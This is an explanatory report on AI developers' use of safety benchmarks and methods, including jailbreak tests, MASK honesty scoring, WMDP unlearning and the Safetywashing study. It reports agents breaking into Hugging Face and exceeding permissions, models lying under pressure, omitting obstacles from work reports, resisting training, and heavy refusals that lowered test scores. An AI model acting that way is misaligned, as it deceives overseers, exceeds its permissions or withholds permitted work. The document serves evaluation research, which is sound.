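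OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, also gives most prominence to newer tests. *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Some older tests remained. Vellum, a software company that reviewed the results, groups GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam with FrontierMath under OpenAI's academic benchmarks.

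OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deals mainly with safety, but its section headings don't name any of the nine safety benchmarks in the Stanford count. They refer to "Static Jailbreak Evaluations" (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), hallucinations in conversations that users had flagged, deception while coding, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. A general heading like the one on jailbreaks may still cover a public test.

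By November, exam scores played little part in the publicity. For GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) highlights Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, and the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with tasks the model completed during testing, such as designing three working electronic devices and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

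Anthropic and OpenAI don't represent the rest of the industry well, since they were among the three companies that reported the most capability results in the Stanford count. A company that had published three capability results and no safety results had few results it could stop reporting.

Outside testers still run older exams after developers stop featuring them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* includes GPQA and MMLU-Pro in its tests of that model, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's safeguards led the model to refuse many questions about biology and cybersecurity, so the testers passed each refused question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With Opus's answers included, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, but its score dropped steeply if refusals counted as wrong, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

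### What published scores leave out

These counts cover only the use that developers disclose, and even in published documents an outsider's contribution is easy to miss. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and added a note two days later on the Center for AI Safety's contribution to VCT, the virology test that Hendrycks described. VCT isn't on the Stanford list either, so that count doesn't include Anthropic's use of it.

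The choice of tests probably exaggerates the gap. Stanford HAI describes the main capability tests as the shared standard for reporting, so a list of them will have many results. AIME 2025, ARC-AGI-2, τ²-bench and Humanity's Last Exam all date from 2025, whereas BBQ dates from 2021 and most of the other safety tests from 2024. A developer that had replaced one of these safety tests with something better would appear to have done less. The Fable 5.1 card has sections on three tests that are not on the list: MASK, SHADE-Arena (a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed) and an outside test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack a model.

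The safety list also includes tests of dangerous capabilities, such as Cybench, which measures hacking skill, and WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers don't always classify tests the same way. OpenAI discusses HealthBench, its own set of medical conversations, in the GPT-6 Astra card, which is mainly about safety, while Anthropic puts it under capabilities.

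A simple count also doesn't measure how much a developer wrote about safety. In the Fable 5.1 card, the capabilities section takes up about 40 pages, and the sections on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents and alignment take up about 125. Some of those pages concern dangerous capabilities, but most of the card is about safety. It contains few safety results that a reader could compare with another company's.

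Stanford HAI similarly accepts that developers run internal evaluations, hire people to attack their models and test for alignment, but finds that they rarely disclose this work through a common set of benchmarks. The main public evaluators don't fill the gap, since most of their tests cover reasoning, coding, mathematics and images.

When a developer reports no result, someone else may still have tested the model. Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know. The AI Index's chart of its results shows DeepSeek-V3.2 at 82% and Llama 4 Maverick at 87%, although neither developer had reported results on any of the nine safety benchmarks.

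Shared tests are useful because outsiders can investigate why scores differ. Anthropic reports a score of 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while Artificial Analysis got 53%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that the model refused 9% of the questions in the outside test. If those questions were of average difficulty, the refusals would have lowered the score from 57.8% to 52.6%, enough to explain the difference. Anyone with the questions and access to the model can check this.

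OpenAI designed the test behind its most prominent safety result for GPT-6 Astra, chose the comparison and announced the result, and no other company has a comparable figure. The test followed an incident in which some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It measures whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task exceeds its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test comes closer to measuring the failure that people worry about than BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, does.

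Developers also publish unflattering safety results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of that system card, notes that the company's own highlights include weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which led it to adjust what the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Anthropic likewise admits that the model behind Fable 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A count of shared benchmarks leaves out these useful disclosures.

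Companies aren't making up for sharing fewer results by becoming more open in other ways. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, Stanford HAI reports. The largest gaps in disclosure are about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, so the fall isn't mainly due to less disclosure about safety tests.

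Even a detailed internal test can leave outsiders unable to judge the decision based on it. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to use it on a hard research task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed it.

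## Which of their safety tools did developers take up?

Developers adopted several of these researchers' safety tests, but often used them for only a year or two or in their own versions. They rarely report using the researchers' safety methods. The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses, has the widest documented use of the tools covered here. Anthropic and xAI report using it, and OpenAI reports using a closely related test.

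### Values and honesty

Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues made ETHICS (2020) to test whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgements. Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. In an invented example of the same style, a man borrows his neighbour's ladder without asking and returns it broken. The model has to classify what he did as wrong or not wrong, and a program checks the answer against a label that several people agreed on.

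ETHICS never became a standard result in launch announcements, but MMLU includes part of it as the Moral Scenarios questions. Any developer that reported MMLU had therefore run part of a safety benchmark, although the overall average hid the result.

MACHIAVELLI (2023), by Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and colleagues, tests how a model behaves rather than what it knows about right and wrong. The model plays 134 text adventure games, where it chooses from a few options at each step and earns points for reaching goals. The scenes are labeled to show when a choice hurts someone, deceives someone or gains power, so researchers can compare the points a model earns with the harm it does. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving well.

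TruthfulQA (2021) was more popular with developers. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote its 817 questions to invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. The score is the share of answers that are true, and admitting ignorance counts as true. OpenAI reported a TruthfulQA result for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta did so for Llama 2 that July. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI instead measured factual errors with the public tests LongFact and FActScore, its own SimpleQA, and questions like those people ask ChatGPT.

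None of these three tests can show that a model is lying, since a false answer may be an honest mistake. MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, distinguishes lies from mistakes. Suppose a model plays the spokesman for a vitamin company, with instructions to protect sales, and says "yes" when someone asks whether vitamin C cures flu. The tester asks the same question in a separate conversation without those instructions. The model lied as the spokesman if it now says "no", but was mistaken if it says "yes" again.

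xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains the scoring. MASK has 1,000 questions, and the dishonesty rate is the share on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. A question on which the model has no stable belief can't count as a lie, so a confused model may look more honest than it is.

Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in MASK. xAI's safety framework (2025) required a rate below 50% for release, but the company had already broken this rule. It released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% a week after publishing an earlier version of the framework with the same limit, according to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding. It then trained Grok 4.1 to deceive less, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives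 a rate of 27%. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June no longer mentions MASK or the limit.

Anthropic also uses MASK, and its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on it. xAI's cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 contain no results on ETHICS or MACHIAVELLI, although Hendrycks helped make both benchmarks and advises xAI.

### Bias

BBQ, which Bowman's group at New York University released in 2021, tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Its questions come in two versions. In the first version of an invented example, a teenager and a pensioner are waiting at a bank's help desk, and the model has to say which of them forgot a password. The passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is that one can't tell. The second version adds that the teenager forgot it, which makes "the teenager" the right answer.

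OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 models on BBQ. The first two columns of figures in the table below are OpenAI's. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures on how often each model guessed and how often its guesses went against the stereotype.

| Model | Correct when the passage leaves the answer open | Correct when the passage gives the answer | Open questions answered with a stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
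| GPT-4o | 97% | 72% | 3% |
| o1 | 96% | 93% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 91% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 88% | 94% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 63% | 94% | 23% |

GPT-4o looks best on the open questions, where the passage doesn't give the answer, but it missed over a quarter of the questions where the passage does, probably by saying that it couldn't tell. A model that always said this would score 100% on the open questions. OpenAI's published figures also show that o1-preview, an early version of o1, answered nearly a quarter of the open questions with a stereotype.

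OpenAI has since replaced BBQ with a test of its own. The only bias test listed in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is First-Person Fairness, which checks whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on what their names suggest about them, such as their gender. This is arguably closer to how people use a chatbot than BBQ is. OpenAI listed the same single test for GPT-5.6. Anthropic still had a section on BBQ in September 2026, five years after the test came out.

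### Refusal under attack

HarmBench and StrongREJECT both measure whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone tries to jailbreak it, but they use different criteria for failure.

HarmBench (2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, contains 510 harmful requests. For most of them, a second model judges whether the tested model carried out the request. The score is the share of attacks that succeed, so a lower score is safer.

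HarmBench has mattered mainly in research. Teams studying attacks on models used to choose their own harmful requests and their own judges, so their success rates couldn't be compared. HarmBench gave them a common set of both and compared 18 ways of attacking models. The circuit breakers paper later used it to show that its defence worked. Security researchers at Cisco tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 of its requests in January 2025, and all 50 attacks succeeded. HarmBench is much less visible among developers, and it doesn't appear in the section headings of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

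Academics at Berkeley designed StrongREJECT (2024) to address a weakness in earlier tests. A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but also make its answer useless, and many graders counted this as a successful attack. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is, so two vague paragraphs about explosives score low because they are of little use to the person asking.

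For o1, OpenAI used StrongREJECT with a strict measure called goodness@0.1, which counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best for each harmful request. If a model completely resists 27 of 30 techniques but fails against the other three, it averages 90% but scores zero on that request. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives StrongREJECT scores of 97% and 96%, but those scores are the share of answers that were not unsafe.

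When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it kept the StrongREJECT name but changed most of the test. It inserted known jailbreaks into its own harmful requests and judged the responses with the graders it already used for ordinary refusals. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored between 99.5% and 99.9% across four kinds of harm, which left almost no room to measure further progress. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced this test with one in which an attacker adapts during a conversation.

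The corresponding test for GPT-6 Astra is much harder to pass. OpenAI gives the attacker a number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists every one. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time would resist all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. OpenAI had good reason to switch, since its version of StrongREJECT had become too easy. But the attackers come from the company's own exercises, so nobody else can run the same test on a competitor's model.

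xAI still used StrongREJECT in August 2026, with an informative result. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows that the model gave in to 0.04% of attacks in the company's own standard collection, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. A reader who saw only the in-house collection would have concluded that the new model was safer in every respect.

xAI has also used AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud with the help of software tools. Hendrycks is one of its authors. The Grok 4 card gives a rate of 14% without jailbreaks, and the Grok 4.20 card gives 30%.

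### Dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone attack people with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so specialists wrote proxy questions about related knowledge, such as the precursors or components of something dangerous, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost over $200,000 to produce.

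The first version had 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist training, reports 3,668. About 1,990 of these concern cybersecurity, 1,270 biology and 408 chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Each question has four options, as in MMLU.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is less informative, because the model may still be unable to turn that knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

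xAI has reported WMDP for at least a year. Grok 4 scored 87% in biology, 83% in chemistry and 79% in cybersecurity in August 2025, and Grok 4.6 scored 90%, 85% and 90% a year later. xAI gives human baselines of 61% for biology and 43% for chemistry. The company had unusually close ties to the test, since Hendrycks was one of its two senior authors and another author, Jimmy Ba, worked at xAI.

The AI Index listed no safety results for Grok 4.1, but the Grok 4 model card, published three months earlier, includes results on three of the nine tests the Index counted: WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay.

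WMDP tests what a model knows about a field, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests whether it can work out why a particular experiment went wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, made the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, and dozens of virologists supplied the questions. Human experts score 22.1%, according to xAI, which reported 60% for Grok 4 on the questions without images. Grok 4.6 reached 67.4%. xAI cautions that such baselines probably understate the performance of experts who have experience with the exact problem.

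Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety's work on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in its system card for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" in its contents. For earlier cards, OpenAI built the test of that name from SecureBio's questions. OpenAI also let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The nonprofit ran the VCT and two other biology tests, and had access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

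Reporting a score doesn't commit a company to acting on it. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI states that the model falls below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. But the June framework cited in the card gives no numbers, so an outsider can't tell how far above the experts' 22.1% a model would have to score before xAI treated it differently. The scores have still had some practical effect. xAI said it added filters against bioweapons-related misuse because of Grok 4's strong biological capabilities.

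### Methods for making models safer

The WMDP paper introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and also proposed removing that knowledge from models, a process called unlearning, so that a jailbroken model would have nothing dangerous to reveal. Its method, first called CUT and now usually RMU, uses extra training to change a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The training scrambles them when the text is about, say, enhancing viruses, and keeps them as they were when the text is harmless.

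In its RMU form, the training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is dangerous text and y is harmless text. The activations are h in the model being trained and h₀ in the original model. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text towards a fixed, meaningless direction u, and c sets how far. The second term penalises any change in activations on harmless text, and α sets how heavily. The method succeeds if the model's WMDP score falls towards 25%, the result of guessing, while its MMLU score barely changes, so MMLU became part of the standard test for a safety method.

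Li and colleagues reported that their method sharply reduced WMDP scores while mostly preserving general ability, and that jailbreaks didn't bring the knowledge back. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore most of that knowledge. The method may therefore mostly hide knowledge rather than delete it, which is a serious weakness if users can train the model further.

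Researchers are still developing unlearning methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both test new ones on WMDP using Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Grok 4.6 belongs to a family with about 1.5 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many. Good results on the small model do not establish whether unlearning works at the scale a leading developer would need.

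xAI reports WMDP without reporting unlearning, the purpose for which its makers designed it. The safeguards in xAI's 2025 framework are training the model to refuse, instructions that it receives before each conversation, and filters on what goes in and comes out. The framework does allow xAI to lift restrictions for vetted users such as safety auditors. Li and colleagues had suggested something similar, with an unlearned model for the public and the full model for approved researchers. xAI's version gets much the same result without changing what the model knows, and there is no evidence that the company took the idea from them.

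CUT grew out of representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2023. They compared a model's activations when it was told to be honest with those when it was told to lie. The average difference gives a direction for honesty. Researchers can measure activations along that direction to detect lying, or shift them along it to make the model more honest.

Anthropic has used a technique related to representation engineering. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, to see whether the model would then behave worse. This shows that the general idea is useful to a developer, but it isn't clear evidence that Anthropic adopted representation engineering itself. Other researchers were developing ways of steering activations at about the same time as Zou and colleagues, and Anthropic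 has its own large research group in this area.

Circuit breakers apply the same kind of idea to refusals, by making a model stop responding when harmful patterns appear in its activations. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company started by some of the people behind the method, to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Gray Swan measured how well the model resists instructions hidden in web pages and other material, but it attributes that resistance to training against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

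Developers sometimes adopt outside methods. xAI trained Grok 4.20 to reason about its refusal policy, in a way it calls similar in spirit to OpenAI's deliberative alignment. For some subjects, it also used techniques similar to safe completions, another OpenAI method. OpenAI, a competitor, had already used both methods on large commercial models.

### Exams, behaviour and methods

The table shows which tools OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2026, judging by the main sections of their cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, plus Anthropic's note on the VCT for Claude Fable 5. A dash means that no named use appears in these sources.

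| Tool | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | Close relative | Yes | Yes |
| WMDP | – | – | Yes |
| MASK | – | Yes | Modified |
| BBQ | Replaced | Yes | – |
| StrongREJECT | Replaced | – | Yes |
| HarmBench | – | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | – | – | – |
| ETHICS | – | – | – |
| MACHIAVELLI | – | – | – |
| Unlearning, representation engineering, circuit breakers | – | – | – |

Developers took up tests of dangerous knowledge more often than tests of behaviour. The three companies made four of six possible uses of the two knowledge tests (67%), counting OpenAI's use of a test closely related to the VCT. They made four of 18 possible uses of the six behaviour tests, which were MASK, BBQ, StrongREJECT, HarmBench, TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI (22%).

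But the VCT accounts for three of the four uses of knowledge tests. Only xAI used WMDP, which is much more like MMLU than the VCT is, while two companies used MASK. If xAI is excluded because of its ties to Hendrycks, the count is two of four possible uses for knowledge tests and two of 12 for behaviour tests. The difference is in the same direction, but it depends entirely on the VCT.

An exam format does not guarantee uptake either. ETHICS has short questions with an answer key, but hardly any developer reported it. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of behaviour, was one that Anthropic kept for years. The VCT and WMDP also help companies apply their own safety policies. xAI listed both in its framework as ways to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A company whose policy requires extra safeguards for such a model needs some test of that kind, but no comparable policy requires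 it to test how a model behaves in a text adventure.

OpenAI's record also suggests that developers didn't reject behaviour tests from the start. The company reported BBQ and StrongREJECT results for o1 in 2024 and later replaced them with its own tests. Counting only what companies used in 2026 therefore understates these tests' success.

Developers adopted the methods least, as expected, since the methods require much more from them. The difference is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because developers can easily publish benchmark scores without disclosing which training methods they use.

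Bowman's newer work, done at Anthropic, includes tests of behaviour that xAI, a direct competitor, has adopted. xAI used a 2023 measure from Bowman and his Anthropic colleagues to test Grok 4.20 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI also built its automated search for bad behaviour on Petri 2.0, an Anthropic tool that Bowman co-wrote.

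### The tool or only its idea

A test in a system card may have changed substantially even if its name is familiar. For example, xAI's latest use of MASK, for Grok 4.6, was a version called "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on this version and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%, while Grok 4.20 had scored 27% on the earlier one.

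xAI's change to the grading is defensible, because a false statement from a model told to act as a spokesman may be no more a lie than an actor's lines. But people also worry about models that deceive because an employer told them to, and MASK was built to apply that sort of pressure. Since xAI changed the grading and the model at the same time, the published scores don't show how much more honest Grok became.

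OpenAI adopted StrongREJECT even more loosely for GPT-5, changing both the requests and the graders. The AI Index credited GPT-5.2 with a StrongREJECT result. OpenAI released that model after GPT-5 and didn't switch to a new test until shortly before GPT-5.4, so the result probably came from its adapted version. If so, OpenAI's only safety result in the Index's count couldn't be compared with anyone else's.

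Scores may not be comparable even when developers report them under a benchmark's original name. In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test through its API and 71% through its website. In the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI listed Grok 4's score as 55%. These differences are larger than the roughly two-point gain from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6.

SecureBio avoided much of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by running the VCT itself. OpenAI supplied the model, and the test's creators decided how to ask the questions and mark the answers.

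## Do safety benchmarks measure more than general ability?

Some safety benchmarks measure more than general ability, but many measure little else. In a 2024 study, about half of the safety benchmarks ranked AI models in much the same order as ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The others ranked the models quite differently, and on several, the more capable models tended to do worse.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Safetywashing* because they worried that if a safety score rises whenever a model gets smarter, a developer can train a larger model and announce the higher score as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing, after "greenwashing", and it can happen without any intention to mislead. Hendrycks proposed the study and decided how to present it. He was partly evaluating his own work, since the safety benchmarks included ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI,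 HarmBench and WMDP, and the capability benchmarks included his MMLU and MATH.

### How the study worked

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in a table. The models came from Meta, Google, Alibaba and five other developers, and anyone could download them. The benchmarks included MMLU, MATH and GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems).

The researchers standardised each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. A value of 1 then means "one standard deviation above the average model" on every test. Adding up the raw scores would have been unfair, because a ten-point lead means more on a test where the models' scores are close together.

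They then combined the 12 columns into one number per model, the capabilities score:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's standardised scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are weights whose squares add up to 1. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread out the models' combined scores as much as possible. The resulting combination, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a single number per model captures most of the differences between the models' scores on the 12 tests.

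If all the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The highest-scoring model, Mixtral 8x22B, got 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model got −7.56. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the team hadn't used a plain average. Co-author adamk replied that their method gives more weight to the tests that best separate the models, but that an average would probably give very similar results.

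Finally, they reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer, then compared the capabilities score with each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Five invented models, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), show how it works.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
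| Ash | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Birch | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cedar | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Elm | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Fir | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On test A, only Cedar and Elm differ in rank, by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test B, the differences are 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, so S is 24 and the correlation is 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. Someone who knew the capability ranks could nearly predict the ranking on test A, but would learn something new from test B.

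Ren and colleagues write these figures as percentages, 90% and −20%, and call them capabilities correlations. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. The capability benchmarks they used correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

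They also compared the safety scores with the computation used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The correlations were mostly similar. ETHICS, for instance, correlated at 82.2% with the capabilities score and 81.6% with computation.

### Results for chat models

| Safety benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 88.8% |
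| ETHICS | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (quality of answers in a conversation) | 78.7% |
| GPQA | 77.7% |
| HarmBench, three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| BBQ Ambiguous (questions the passage leaves open) | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

ETHICS scores correlated with general ability about as strongly as MMLU scores did (83.2%) and more strongly than MATH scores did (61.5%), even though MMLU and MATH were both part of the capabilities score. A developer who already had an MMLU result would have learned little from running ETHICS.

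MACHIAVELLI is also about ethics, but its results were very different. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. More capable models know more about morality but don't necessarily behave better. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction to judge a new benchmark without measuring how closely its scores correlate with general ability.

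WMDP's large negative correlation comes from its reversed scoring. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, so a model counts as safer if it gets more questions wrong. More capable models know more about these subjects, as they do about most others, so their safety scores are lower. Without the reversal, the correlations would be between 81.1% and 87.5%, much like those of an ordinary knowledge test. The reversal makes WMDP hard to use for safetywashing, because training a larger model lowers the safety score. To raise it, a developer has to remove or block the dangerous knowledge, or build a model that knows less about everything.

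Some tests of robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, correlated strongly with general capability, and others did not. ANLI, a language test, consists of examples that fooled the models of the time, and ImageNet-A, by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues, does something similar with photographs. Later models got better at these examples, and the correlations with capability were 81.5% for ANLI and 97.9% for ImageNet-A. (For image models, the measure of capability was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition test.) But when an attacker made small changes to a picture that were calculated to mislead the model, the correlation was −41.8%, close to the results for jailbreaks. Collecting whatever current models get wrong produces a difficult test, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam, but not necessarily a safety test.

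### One property, two measures

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 should be correct. This is useful for safety because users can tell when to double-check an answer.

Researchers have two common ways to measure it, and in both of them a lower score is better. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. RMS calibration error (RMS stands for "root mean square") compares the confidence with the share of answers that were right at that level of confidence. If c is the confidence and p(c) is that share, then:

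Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term alone. The second term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and it doesn't measure how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right. It is perfectly calibrated, so its first term is 0, and its second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model assigns 100% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right. Its first term is 0.1² = 0.01, and its second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

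| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model has the better Brier score although it is worse calibrated. The Brier score also tracked accuracy closely in real models answering MMLU questions, with a correlation of 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. (Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same questions here instead of the capabilities score.) The correlations for RMS calibration error were higher on two other tests, at 47.9% and 38.6%, so it separates calibration from general ability much better than the Brier score does but can still partly reflect ability.

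The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating a single model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

### Progress beyond what ability brings

Ren and colleagues wanted to measure differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway. Suppose models with last year's level of capability typically score 70 on an honesty test, and models with this year's level typically score 80. If a developer's score rises from 70 to 82 over that year, only two of the 12 points gained are differential progress.

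"Safetywashing" accuses Google DeepMind of overlooking how much a safety benchmark can reflect general ability. In its report on Gemma, a family of open models, the company presented its score on BBQ Disambiguated as a safety result. This part of the BBQ bias benchmark uses questions whose answers are given in the passage, so a model mostly needs to read carefully, and scores have a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities. BBQ's makers included these questions only as a check on the ones whose passages leave the answer open. A high score on BBQ Disambiguated alone is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

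The BBQ case also made Ren and colleagues doubt that instructions from a benchmark's makers would prevent misuse. They preferred measures with a built-in control for ability, such as RMS calibration error. Anyone who releases a safety benchmark, they recommended, should publish its capabilities correlation and look for properties that don't improve with ability. They also said developers should claim progress on safety only when safety improves relative to general ability. In the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they advised researchers to favour measures that are not highly correlated with scale.

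"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" attributes safetywashing partly to companies' public relations and partly to researchers who describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants. It also blames "safety by association", in which people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it. This criticism is in some tension with how Hendrycks, a co-author, describes his own work. He has called his research AI safety since his first paper, yet the study treats his MMLU and MATH benchmarks as plain capability benchmarks.

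### Objections

On LessWrong, nostalgebraist asked why the study relied on correlation when the worry was about slope, meaning how many points a safety score gains as capability rises. Suppose two safety tests both correlate with capability at 80%, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and 1 point on the other. Moving up one standard deviation in capability would typically add 12 points on the first test but only 0.8 on the second, which is too little to present as a breakthrough. adamk largely agreed, saying that the team hadn't thought very hard about the choice and had used correlation to have one standard measure. He added that targeted safety work would usually stand out on a test where scores hardly vary, even if the correlation was high.

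Another reader, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and have had more safety training, so a safety score may rise with capability even though capability didn't cause the improvement. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, even WMDP could show a positive correlation. Researchers could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

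adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the models and don't establish a cause. He saw them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and suggested comparing only models trained in similar ways. Ren and colleagues had also recommended measuring the correlations again whenever training methods change.

The study's results show how much the training matters. The team repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

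| Safety benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA, truth of answers in the model's own words | 74.7% | 32.8% |
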